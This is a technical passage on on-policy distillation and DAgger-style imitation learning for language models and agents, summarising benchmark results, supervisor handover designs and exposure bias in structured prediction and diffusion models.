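The lab started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, and trained it on a larger model's solutions to 400,000 prompts. The trained model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The supervisor was the finished Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model the lab had planned to use.

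Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reaching 70% with more demonstrations would take about two million prompts. That would need nine times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the demonstrations already existed, and about 30 times as much if the supervisor had to write them. The lab didn't run the larger training, so these ratios depend on an extrapolated curve. They also leave out the first 400,000 demonstrations, which both methods need. Based on the lab's computation estimates, including those demonstrations reduces the advantage of on-policy distillation from about 30-fold to about fourfold.

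*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same eight-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on text generated by the supervisor.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's texts only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 90.0% | not reported |
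| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. The Qwen team argues that it widens the range of problems the model can solve, because only distillation raised the share solved at least once. This is weak evidence, since the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one problem out of 30. The gain on the 2025 problems was the same size.

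These comparisons assume the supervisor already exists. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained its own supervisor by applying reinforcement learning to the base Qwen3-8B for 70 updates. It then distilled the supervisor back into the base model, which matched the supervisor in fewer than ten updates, with 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. Distillation needs less computation because the model copies a strategy that reinforcement learning had to find by trial and error. It therefore saves computation overall only if a good supervisor already exists or several models will learn from it.

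An earlier version of the same model can also be the supervisor. In the lab's experiment with company documents, mixing in Qwen3-8B's own chat answers didn't fully prevent a loss in its ability to follow instructions, and its score on that ability fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought that score back up to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

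In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to repair models they had compressed to fewer than three bits per weight. They first trained the compressed models on fixed texts with a full-precision supervisor. After this training, the Qwen3 models kept 86% of their original performance on questions that required no writing, 56% on school mathematics with answers of about 130 tokens, and 16% on competition problems with answers of about 3,200 tokens. The longer tasks are also harder, so length may not explain the whole decline.

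One of these models, with 0.6 billion parameters, ended 70% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems by repeating itself. On-policy distillation cut this to 17%, close to the uncompressed model's 12%, and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%. Across four models and two levels of compression, average performance on the same problems rose from 35% to 70% of the uncompressed models' level. Continued training on fixed texts improved performance much less with the same number of updates, but the on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers, so the supervisor's scores may not explain all of the difference.

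### How it differs from DAgger

DAgger retrains on every label collected so far, but on-policy distillation usually updates the model on the latest texts and then discards them. Lin and colleagues point out that this amounts to online gradient descent, which has guarantees comparable to DAgger's if the loss is strongly convex. Reusing old texts would also bias the single-token scores, whose average equals the reverse KL only if the current model wrote the tokens. Discarding old labels loses little because new ones are easy to produce.

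On-policy distillation also requires the supervisor's token probabilities. A person can't supply these, and a company that sells access to a model may return only text. The two models must normally divide text into the same tokens. A developer without the probabilities could still ask for the supervisor's next token at each position, as in Lin and colleagues' simpler version, but labelling a 1,000-token answer might take 1,000 requests.

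The biggest difference from DAgger is that the label scores the model's token instead of supplying the right one. A DAgger supervisor who saw "12 × 8 =" would supply "96". The score described above only makes "86" less likely, and the model can't learn "96" directly from the scores unless it writes that token itself. This is one reason to train on the supervisor's texts first, as Thinking Machines Lab and the Qwen team did. Methods that compare full probabilities, such as GKD, don't have this problem because their labels include the tokens the supervisor would have preferred.

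### When the supervisor continues a mistake

A supervisor that can solve a problem may still be unable to rescue another model's bad solution. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the model treated the question as pure arithmetic. The supervisor, which solved the puzzle correctly on its own, heavily penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which followed from the text before it. At that point, the training signal favours finishing the bad argument over going back to fix it.

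Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this problem reversed exposure bias, in which the supervisor now has to work from prefixes it would never write. They tested it with two large supervisors and a four-billion-parameter model. The supervisors consistently gave the model's tokens lower probabilities than the model did. Even a perfect supervisor would give those tokens lower log probabilities on average, because reverse KL is never negative, so this result doesn't show that the supervisors were wrong. The researchers also found that as the texts got longer, the supervisors' predictions after the model's text grew less like their predictions after their own text. But two texts that have diverged need different continuations, so this isn't conclusive either.

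*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has better evidence. It measured how often a supervisor reached the right answer when continuing the model's solutions from different points. The supervisor's accuracy fell quickly towards the model's own as the model's part of the solution grew longer. If the supervisor can't recover from a long, faulty beginning, its labels after that point are unlikely to teach the model to recover. In mathematics, a supervisor may even continue a model's endless repetition.

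A higher test score isn't enough to make a good supervisor. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the supervisor must also reason in a way that is compatible with the model's and have abilities beyond what the model has seen in training. A developer choosing between supervisors could have each one finish some of the model's own partial solutions, as Lin and colleagues did, and compare how often they succeed.

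**Backtracking.** Wang, Yan and colleagues' repair, MOTAB, lets the model make small mistakes but stops it when it strays too far. It works in four steps:

1. After each reasoning step, the supervisor computes the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give 0.43.
2. If this falls below a limit, a program looks back for the step with the sharpest drop. The limit is lower where the supervisor itself is unsure, because several continuations may be acceptable there.
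3. The supervisor writes a new solution from just before that step.
4. The training text keeps the model's faulty steps, adds a linking phrase, and then gives the supervisor's solution.

The model therefore learns to recover from its own mistake, even though the supervisor wrote the correction as a continuation of text that didn't contain the mistake. MOTAB improved average performance on reasoning tasks by about 3%. It takes more computation than ordinary scoring because the supervisor has to write text as well as score it.

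### Early and late tokens

If the supervisor's labels get worse as the text goes on, the model should learn more from early tokens than from late ones. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a four-billion-parameter supervisor. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, but the model learned very little from training on only the last 30%. Poor late labels may not be the only reason, since a better opening also changes everything the model writes afterwards.

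The paper's repair gives later tokens less weight, especially after large disagreements. If $A_k$ is the score of token $k$ and the answer has $T$ tokens, the weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}.$$

In a four-token answer whose first three scores are −0.1, −2.0 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.96, 0.19 and 0. The second token, which caused the large disagreement, keeps nearly all its weight, while the tokens after it lose most or all of theirs.

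With a four-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter supervisor, accuracy on AIME 2025 after ten updates was 49.3% with this weighting and 42.4% without it. The lead had shrunk to 1.7 points by the end of training, so the weighting mainly sped up training. A developer could get some of the same speedup by having the model write shorter texts.

**Branching.** *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects more text from the positions that matter most. The model generates one answer, and the method selects up to three positions where the model's predictions are uncertain or differ from the supervisor's. The model then generates two new continuations from each position, and the supervisor scores everything. This gives up to seven answers, which take less compute to generate than seven separate ones because they share some of their beginnings.

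In mathematics, this method, BranchOPD, averaged 44.4% accuracy, compared with 25.8% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Most of the difference came from a separate penalty that taught the model to stop after its final answer. With the same penalty, ordinary distillation reached 38.9%, so branching itself added 5.4 points. Writing seven separate answers per problem, also with the penalty, gave 39.1%, so where the extra text started evidently mattered more than how much there was.

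### Unstable updates

A single token can dominate an update if the supervisor gives it a probability near zero. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the supervisor gives it one in a million, the score is about −13.1, more than 20 times the size of the −0.61 in the worked example. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, identify such extreme scores as a major cause of unstable training.

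Their method, TrOPD, treats a token's score as reliable with probability

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},\,1\right).$$

In the worked example, this is 0.54 for the overused first token, 1 for the second, and nearly zero for the one-in-a-million token. Where the program rejects a score, it instead uses forward KL over the supervisor's most probable tokens, which shows the model what to write, as a DAgger label would. TrOPD also has the model continue some solutions that the supervisor began.

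Xing and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three sets of competition problems. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised average accuracy from 41.3% to 46.8%, and TrOPD raised it to 49.9%. Capping extreme scores, which is much easier to implement, reached 47.9%, about a third of TrOPD's gain over ordinary distillation. Using the truncated forward KL at every position reduced accuracy to 1.4%.

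Forward KL can also produce very large gradients when the model gives almost no probability to a token to which the supervisor gives high probability. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports gradients above ten million for such tokens. The size depends on which variable the gradient is taken with respect to. If that variable is the network's raw output for a token, before conversion to a probability, the gradient is the difference between the two models' probabilities for the token, which can't exceed 1.

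Their remedy, Veto, gives the model an easier target between its own distribution and the supervisor's:

$$Q(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi^*(a\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the target probabilities in the worked example are about 0.77, 0.23 and 0.005. At first, the model has to raise the second token's probability from 0.08 to 0.23, instead of to 0.49. $\beta$ falls to zero during training, so the final target is the supervisor's own distribution. On school mathematics, Veto reached 39.9% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. On a programming test, Veto scored 29.0%, while ordinary on-policy distillation scored 22.9%, below the 26.9% from plain fine-tuning.

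### Mixed labels

Better labels on the supervisor's own texts may sometimes be enough. Wang and colleagues combine two losses on those texts. One trains the model to predict the token the supervisor wrote, and the other trains it to match the supervisor's probabilities for every possible next token.

The mixture made the model match the supervisor less closely on the training texts, but it more than compensated by reducing exposure bias. Wang and colleagues argue that the single token discourages risky alternatives at bridges, where only one token will do, while the full probabilities preserve variety in gardens. With unlimited data and a large enough model, both kinds of label would lead to the same result under forward KL, so the benefit must come from the limits of real training.

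Across seven pairs of models, their methods outperformed on-policy alternatives on reasoning and programming tests and cut the cost of training by a factor of 9.7. Most of the saving is plausible because the model doesn't write anything during training. Lin and colleagues also found in translation that richer labels can bring much of the gain without the model's own text. A developer who has the supervisor's probabilities should therefore try them on existing texts first, then test whether on-policy distillation adds enough to justify its cost.

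## Agents that act over many turns

A language-model agent can run a command, edit a file or search the web, and it reads the result before deciding what to do next. Its mistakes can change the situation it has to deal with next, as ALVINN's did on the road. A wrong line of algebra changes only the text, and the model can correct it further down, but a wrong edit changes a file that later commands use whether or not the model has noticed the mistake.

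### Turns and their labels

In each turn, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes some reasoning and a tool call, and receives the tool's output. The state is the whole history up to that point, and the horizon is the number of turns, which can reach 80 when an agent repairs software.

The label for each turn is the full turn the supervisor would have written in that state, including the reasoning and the tool call. The model trains on this label with a log loss on each token. Tool outputs stay in the history as context, but the loss excludes them because the model never has to write them.

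*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a command-line task in which a small model had to save a list of file names without the "./" that some commands put in front. The model listed the folder, created an output directory and ran a command that left the "./" in place. The supervisor took over at the fourth turn, noticed the wrong names in the output and overwrote the file with a correct list. It spent two more turns checking the file and confirming the task was complete. In its own demonstration of this task, the supervisor had used the right command from the start, so the demonstration contains no example of the repair.

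The supervisor should write the whole turn itself. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compared turns that a supervisor wrote in full with turns that it continued from the model's reasoning, or from the reasoning and half of the tool call. Given the same history, continuing the model's turn could lead the supervisor to a less useful action.

A supervisor needs only the text of the history to write one label. Before the supervisor can also act, a program must restore the files and running processes to the state the model left them in, either from a saved copy or by rerunning the model's commands.

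Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far agents drift from a supervisor. The supervisor was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They ran it and two models trained on its demonstrations 50 times on each of ten programming tasks. An embedding model turned each history into a list of numbers, with similar histories getting similar numbers. The distance between the trained models' histories and the supervisor's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Some of that difference may be harmless, since two programmers can fix a bug in different ways. But *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* counted mistakes, and found an uncorrected earlier error in 83% to 85% of the model's histories, compared with only 14% to 19% of the supervisor's.

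### Three designs

| | Lauffer and colleagues | *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* | *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The model, then the supervisor until the run ends | A random draw decides at every turn | The model, then the supervisor for a few turns |
| Turns with a label | The supervisor's | All | The supervisor's |
| Runs kept | Those that pass the tests without long repetition | Those that submit a solution | All, in the basic version |
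| Rounds of collection | One | Five | One |

Lauffer and colleagues draw the handover turn at random between 0 and 30. A program then rewrites the history in the supervisor's usual format, with no hint that another model wrote it. In one run, the task was to fix a bug in YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files. The model spent 29 turns searching the code and rereading pieces of the same three files. The supervisor then read two more pieces, found the faulty lines, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and fixed the bug.

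Training covers only the supervisor's turns in such a run. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its own turns, nearly all the benefit disappeared. A seven-billion-parameter model did equally well either way.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original algorithm. The supervisor labels every turn, including those the model carries out. The supervisor's share of the turns, $\beta$, is 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. Even then, only about 1% of runs begin with five turns in a row by the model ($0.4^5\approx0.01$). The training data therefore contain very few long histories that the model wrote alone, although it will face such histories in use. DAgger's guarantee requires the supervisor's average share to go to zero, so it doesn't cover this schedule.

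The paper also tests a version in which the model acts for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the supervisor finishes the run. The handover follows AggreVaTe, but the labels are the supervisor's actions instead of measured costs.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* takes a model trained on demonstrations, runs it, and has the supervisor take over at a random turn for a limited number of turns. The paper then trains the original model afresh on both the demonstrations and the supervisor's continuations.

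### Results on software repair

The first two studies used SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems from GitHub. An agent solves a problem if its patch, a change to the code, passes the project's tests. The table shows how Lauffer and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored after additional training on different data.

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
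| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

The second and last rows use almost the same number of runs, so replacing a third of the demonstrations with handover runs raised the score by four points, or 20 problems. Training on the model's own successful runs, with no labels from the supervisor, made this model much worse.

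The gain doesn't seem to come from escaping loops like the one in the YamlLint run. Runs ended without a patch 17.6% of the time after training on demonstrations alone and 18.1% of the time with the best mixture. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures, and it attributed about half of these cases to loops for both models. So the patches submitted by the model trained on the best mixture must have been correct more often.

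*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* trained two smaller models, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 programming model as the supervisor. The paper reports scores on the 466 problems that ran in its test environment.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Successful demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
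| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Model starts, supervisor finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random draw at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

At each size, models trained with the random draw solved about 18 more problems than those trained with on-policy distillation. The comparison with demonstrations is less fair, because only 684 demonstrations passed the tests and were used for training, while the newer methods collected 512 runs in each of five rounds. A separate comparison with equal numbers of training samples supports the same ranking. On a fixed set of 100 problems, the smaller model reached 26% with the random draw and never more than 20% with demonstrations. Reinforcement learning used a smaller set of 293 tasks, so its poor result is weak evidence about the method in general.

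The paper also measured the reverse KL divergence between model and supervisor on states from the model's own runs. For the smaller model, training on demonstrations first reduced the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10 nats per token, but further training raised it to 0.126. With either mixed method, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This pattern is expected under covariate shift. But the two mixed methods differed by almost three points in problems solved despite having nearly the same divergence, so average divergence alone isn't enough to identify the better agent.

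Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the failures into categories. Almost every trained model submitted a patch in at least 97% of runs, so most of the differences are in patch quality. For the smaller model, the percentages work out to about 71 patches with syntax or runtime errors after training on demonstrations and 52 with the random draw. Patches to the wrong file fell from about 83 to 65. Patches that ran but didn't solve the problem rose from about 194 to 212, so some of the improvement was only a shift from crude mistakes to subtler ones.

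Another contrast in the paper is much weaker. The paper reports that repetitive loops caused 44% of the cases in which the model trained by on-policy distillation submitted nothing. But that model failed to submit in only 1.5% of its 466 runs, so the 44% amounts to about three runs.

### How long the supervisor should continue

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* measures supervision in two ways. The first is the total cost of running the supervisor, including on runs that a filter later discards. The second is the number of supervisor tokens in the training data, which determines how much computation training takes. Earlier studies often compared methods by the number of runs they kept, which leaves out the cost of the discarded runs.

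For a supervisor that a company rents by the token, the first cost is

$$C=p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}}-N_{\text{cache}})+p_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}}+p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}},$$

where the $N$s count tokens and the $p$s are prices. $N_{\text{in}}$ is the text the supervisor reads, $N_{\text{cache}}$ is the part of it that the provider has stored from the previous call, and $N_{\text{out}}$ is the text it writes. Stored text costs about a tenth as much as new text, and written text costs four or five times as much.

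The first turn after a handover therefore costs much more than the next few. Suppose the history is 20,000 tokens long, and each turn adds 500 tokens from the supervisor and 500 from the tool. Suppose also that, per 1,000 tokens, reading new tokens costs 1 unit, reading stored tokens costs 0.1 and writing costs 5. The first turn then costs $20+2.5=22.5$ units, the second $2+1+2.5=5.5$, and the third 5.6. Three consecutive turns in one run cost 33.6 units, about half the price of one turn in each of three runs.

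The study tested different lengths on three benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require several Wikipedia searches, with at most five turns. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, with up to 50 turns. OpenThoughts-TB-Dev has 70 command-line tasks. The table compares a few supervisor turns with the two extremes, without filtering.

| Benchmark | Supervisor turns | Accuracy compared with one turn | Accuracy compared with finishing the run | Supervisor cost compared with finishing the run |
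|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | +0.4 points | −0.1 points | −14% |
| Command line | 3 | +7.8 points | −0.6 points | −22% |
| ALFWorld | 5 | +2.8 points | −1.8 points | −22% |

A few turns clearly beat one turn on HotpotQA and the command-line tasks, but on ALFWorld the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Stopping after a few turns saved money compared with finishing the run but didn't improve accuracy. On ALFWorld, finishing the run gave the highest score, and stopping after three turns clearly lowered it, by 3.8 points.

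One turn may be too short to show a whole repair, as in the file-name task, where the supervisor also had to check its work. But as with the letters that people continued, only the first label in a continuation is for a state that the model reached alone, which is a third of the labels with three turns and one in 20 with 20 turns. The later labels are for states that the supervisor's good work created, and ordinary demonstrations already cover similar states. Three to five turns is a reasonable starting point for long tasks, but the study gives no rule for choosing the number without testing.

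Continuations were also a better use of money than more demonstrations. On the command-line tasks, using ten times as many demonstrations raised the score only from 11.4% to 13.2%. Adding 760 three-turn continuations to 760 demonstrations raised it to 19.1%, with a supervisor cost 83% lower than that of the best model trained on demonstrations alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was only half a point, at 20% lower cost, and there was no clear gain on ALFWorld.

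Replacing the demonstrations with more three-turn continuations, while keeping the total number of examples the same, lowered the command-line score to 14.7%. Lauffer and colleagues also found that mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone.

The study also compared short continuations with on-policy distillation on ALFWorld, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In homes that the model hadn't seen in training, three-turn continuations raised its success rate from 71.5% to 77.2% and took 0.67 hours on an H100 graphics processor. On-policy distillation took 9.9 hours and never got above 72.9%. Much of that time was spent waiting, because each update needs new runs from the current model, and on-policy distillation used only about twice as much computation. The study trained with each method only once, so the results don't establish a general ranking, but they do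 show that a developer can improve a model without the supervisor's token probabilities.

### Where to hand over

Lauffer and colleagues divided their handover runs into three equal groups and trained a model on each, adding the same number of demonstrations each time. The model trained on handovers at turns 0 to 6 solved 31.0% of 500 problems, compared with 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The difference between the earliest and latest groups is only eight problems, although later handovers should help more because the model has had more time to reach states through its own actions.

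A late handover also makes the supervisor's task harder. *TCOD* (2026) and *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) both report that supervisors give the model's text lower and lower probabilities as a run goes on. As with long mathematical solutions, lower probabilities alone don't show that the supervisor's labels are getting worse. *TCOD* trains on short runs first and gradually lengthens them. The other method mixes supervisor turns into early runs and phases them out.

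Choosing a turn at random can still favor long tasks. Suppose half the tasks take two turns and half take 100. If a program draws a number from 1 to 100 and discards the draw when the run has already ended, the long tasks supply 98% of the handovers. Lauffer and colleagues' rule also favors long tasks, although its limit of 30 turns reduces the effect. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* instead picks one of the run's $T$ turns with equal probability after the run ends, so each kind of task supplies half of the handovers.

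Waiting for the end means restoring the environment afterwards, which can be slow. The study describes a way to avoid most of this work. Before the run, the program draws a turn from 1 to $T_0$, the longest possible run. If the agent is still working at that turn, the supervisor takes over on the spot. If the run ends sooner, the program picks one of its turns at random and restores the environment there. Each turn then has probability

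$$\frac1{T_0}+\frac{T_0-T}{T_0}\cdot\frac1T=\frac1T,$$

exactly as if the program had always waited.

A supervisor can also search a run for the turns that decided its outcome, as in *PivotOPD* (2026). It labels the right action at those turns, then labels several turns of recovery from the state that the model's original mistake created, so the model can learn both to avoid the error and to repair it. In 78% of failed ALFWorld runs, at least one turn the supervisor picked was within one turn of a true turning point, at least twice the rate for random picks.

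*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) describes a method called SCoRe, in which the supervisor replaces only the wrong step and the model then continues. The supervisor may step in several times in one run. Because the model continues after each correction, most of the history stays in its own style, but the supervisor must read the whole run and judge each step correctly.

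### Which runs to keep

Many developers train only on runs that pass the tests, which can waste most of the supervisor's work. Lauffer and colleagues found that 62% of their handover runs passed on their first set of tasks. On a harder set only 12% did, so the supervisor had to work through about eight runs for each one they kept.

The filter also changes which states remain in the data. Suppose the supervisor can rescue 90% of runs with a small mistake and 10% of runs with a serious one. If the two are equally common, filtering out the failed runs reduces the share of these runs with serious mistakes from half to a tenth, even though those are the mistakes for which the model most needs help.

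*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found no clear benefit in accuracy from keeping only successful continuations on HotpotQA or ALFWorld. The filter reduced the amount of training text by 32% and 11%, respectively, but it didn't reduce the supervisor's work, which was already done by then. A failed run can still contain good labels, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* got its results while keeping every run that submitted a valid patch, whether or not the patch was correct.

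Filtering before the supervisor starts is cheaper. In the study, calling the supervisor only for runs that the model had failed, and keeping only the successful continuations, cut the supervisor's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by half a point. Cutting each continuation after three turns on HotpotQA, or five on ALFWorld, brought accuracy back to within 0.14 points of keeping everything. The discarded turns made up only about 2% of the text and probably came from runs in which the supervisor itself struggled for a long time, which would make them poor examples.

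This approach needs a reliable check of whether the model succeeded. The command-line training tasks had no such check, so the study used unfiltered continuations. The large gain on those tasks suggests that unfiltered continuations are a good default when no check exists.

A run that passes the tests isn't always a good training example. Some of Lauffer and colleagues' successful runs contained long loops, so they removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file reads in a row. For the larger model, this removed only 45 runs, or 3.6% of the data, but leaving them in reduced the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. For the smaller model, leaving such runs in reduced the score on a related test from 17% to 11%.

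But a repetition rule can remove useful recoveries. The YamlLint run has more than 20 file reads in a row, nearly all of them by the model, so the rule as written would discard it. Since training skips the model's turns, a developer could try applying the rule only to the supervisor's part of each run.

### Larger models and human supervisors

The models in these comparisons are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest is Lauffer and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, and the others have eight billion or fewer. The best of them solved 40% of SWE-bench Verified. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so a random handover would more often happen at a point where nothing has gone wrong. Choosing failed runs or searching for the mistake should then matter more.

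Developers use supervisor labels on a model's own turns in full training pipelines, mostly through on-policy distillation with several supervisors. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an agent that learned from four specialised models, with each run scored by one of them, chosen by task type. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent that also learned from a set of specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining a specialist in agent tasks with one in alignment. The method is evidently practical at this scale, but these pipelines also include other kinds of training, so a finished model's score can't show how much the labels on its own turns contributed.

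The supervisors in all these studies are also models. A person's effort would be just as uneven, since someone who takes over at turn 30 must first read 29 turns of commands and output, but can then add a few more turns with fairly little extra work. Single-turn labels are therefore even less efficient for people than for models.

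## Outputs that are not produced in sequence

A robot or an agent acts over time, so each of its outputs can affect the next. An image, a labelled map or a set of answers has no natural first part, but errors can still compound if the model takes its own earlier output as input while producing the final result. The compounding depends on how often the model does this, not on the size of the output.

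We can count these self-readings along the longest chain of model calls in which each call takes in what the previous one produced.

| Output | How the model produces it | Size | Self-readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of a photograph | One pass | 1 label | 0 |
| Map with a class for every pixel | One pass | 262,144 labels | 0 |
| Three-level tree of summaries | 100 passages, then 10 groups of 10, then the whole | 111 summaries | 2 |
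| Generated image | 50 denoising steps | 262,144 pixels | 49 |
| Letter | One token after another | 600 tokens | 599 |

In the bounds for long runs, the horizon $T$ is one more than this count. For the pixel map $T$ is 1, so $T^2\epsilon$ and $T\epsilon$ are equal. If the network mislabels 1% of the pixels, we expect about 2,600 wrong labels, but none of them causes another. They may still cluster because they share a cause, such as glare hiding a kerb. Relabelling adds nothing here, because the network's only input is the photograph.

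The count is the number of chances an error has to spread. How far the error spreads also depends on how much of the model's input is its own output and on whether later steps can correct the error.

### Choosing an order

In structured prediction, the parts of an output constrain one another, as the letters of a word do. A program that recognises a handwritten word has images of all the letters from the start, so it can predict them in any order. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on about 6,600 handwritten words, or 52,000 letters, and predicted the letters from left to right.

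A linear classifier that judged each letter separately got 82% right. Adding the previous letter to its input, and always supplying the correct one in training, raised this to 83.6%. In use, however, the classifier received its own guess of the previous letter. DAgger trained it on those guesses and reached 85.5%. It got about 1,000 more letters right than the classifier trained on correct letters, a slightly larger gain than the one from adding the previous letter.

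Nobody had to supply new labels, because an image of an "e" shows an "e" whatever the classifier guessed for the previous letter. The new training data change how much the classifier relies on that guess. If "u" always follows "q" in the training words, a classifier trained on correct letters learns to rely heavily on a "q" to predict that the next letter is "u". If it then misreads a "g" as a "q", it will probably get the next letter wrong too. Training on its own guesses, which include some of these false "q"s, teaches it to give the image more weight.

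A word in this collection has about eight letters, so the classifier receives its own previous guess about seven times per word, and that guess makes up only 26 of its 154 inputs. Errors therefore had little opportunity to spread from one letter to the next.

### Passing guesses between neighbours

A laser scanner records a street as a cloud of points, and each point needs a label such as road, wall, tree trunk or wire. A point on a thin upright object could belong to a trunk or a pole, but leaves just above it make a trunk more likely. Older algorithms account for this by passing "messages" about probable labels between neighbouring points, using formulas derived from a model of which labels tend to occur near each other.

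*Learning Message-Passing Inference Machines for Structured Prediction* (Ross, Munoz and colleagues, 2011) replaced the formulas with trained classifiers. In the first pass, a classifier predicts each point's label from local measurements. In each later pass, it also receives the neighbours' latest predictions. The same method works on an image, with patches in place of points. A program that makes three passes uses its own predictions as input in two of them, however many points the cloud has. The count could be far higher if the program updated the points one at a time and used the newest nearby predictions for each update.

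If each pass has its own classifier, the method trains the classifiers in order, as in forward training, which is easy when there are only a few passes. If all the passes share one classifier, DAgger can train it. The correct label for a point is its true class, even when the predictions for its neighbours are wrong.

A classifier is more accurate on scans it trained on than on new ones, so a second pass that trains on the first pass's guesses about those same scans will learn to rely too heavily on neighbouring guesses. A developer can avoid this by training the first pass on some of the scans and collecting its guesses on the others.

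A set of known answers can similarly provide the labels. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a search model for questions that require several passages. Each passage the model finds becomes part of the next query, so a wrong one stays in every later query. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and the first search returns a passage about another film with the same title. The question still requires the same passages, so the known list of them provides a label in every state without further labeling. The training procedure is DAgger with this list as the supervisor.

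### Images made from noise

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. In training, a program takes a real image $x_0$, adds random noise $\epsilon$, and has the network predict that noise from the mixture

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this on the result. It trains on noised real images but in use denoises its own partial results.

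The training label is the noise that the program added. A partial result from generation has no such label, because no real image lies behind it. For example, a pixel with $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ and a noisy value of 1.0 could have a true value of 0.5 with noise of 1, or a true value of −0.5 with noise of about 2.3. In training, the program has a record of which is correct, but in generation neither is. The ideal prediction would average over all the real images that could lie behind the noisy image, and nobody can calculate that average.

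Ning, Sangineto and colleagues measured how errors build up (*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, 2023). They added noise to real images, had a model remove it, and compared 50,000 results with real images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of two sets of images are more alike.

| Denoising steps | FID, standard training | FID, input perturbation |
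|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 1.81 | 1.59 |
| 500 | 2.59 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 3.54 | 2.74 |

The standard model's score was 3.6 times as high with ten times as many steps, so there is no sign of quadratic growth. The longer runs also started from noisier images, which preserve less of the original, so part of the rise would occur even if errors didn't accumulate.

Input perturbation, the remedy in the last column, adds a second, smaller dose of random noise $\xi$ to the training input:

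$$y_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+\gamma\xi),\qquad\gamma=0.1.$$

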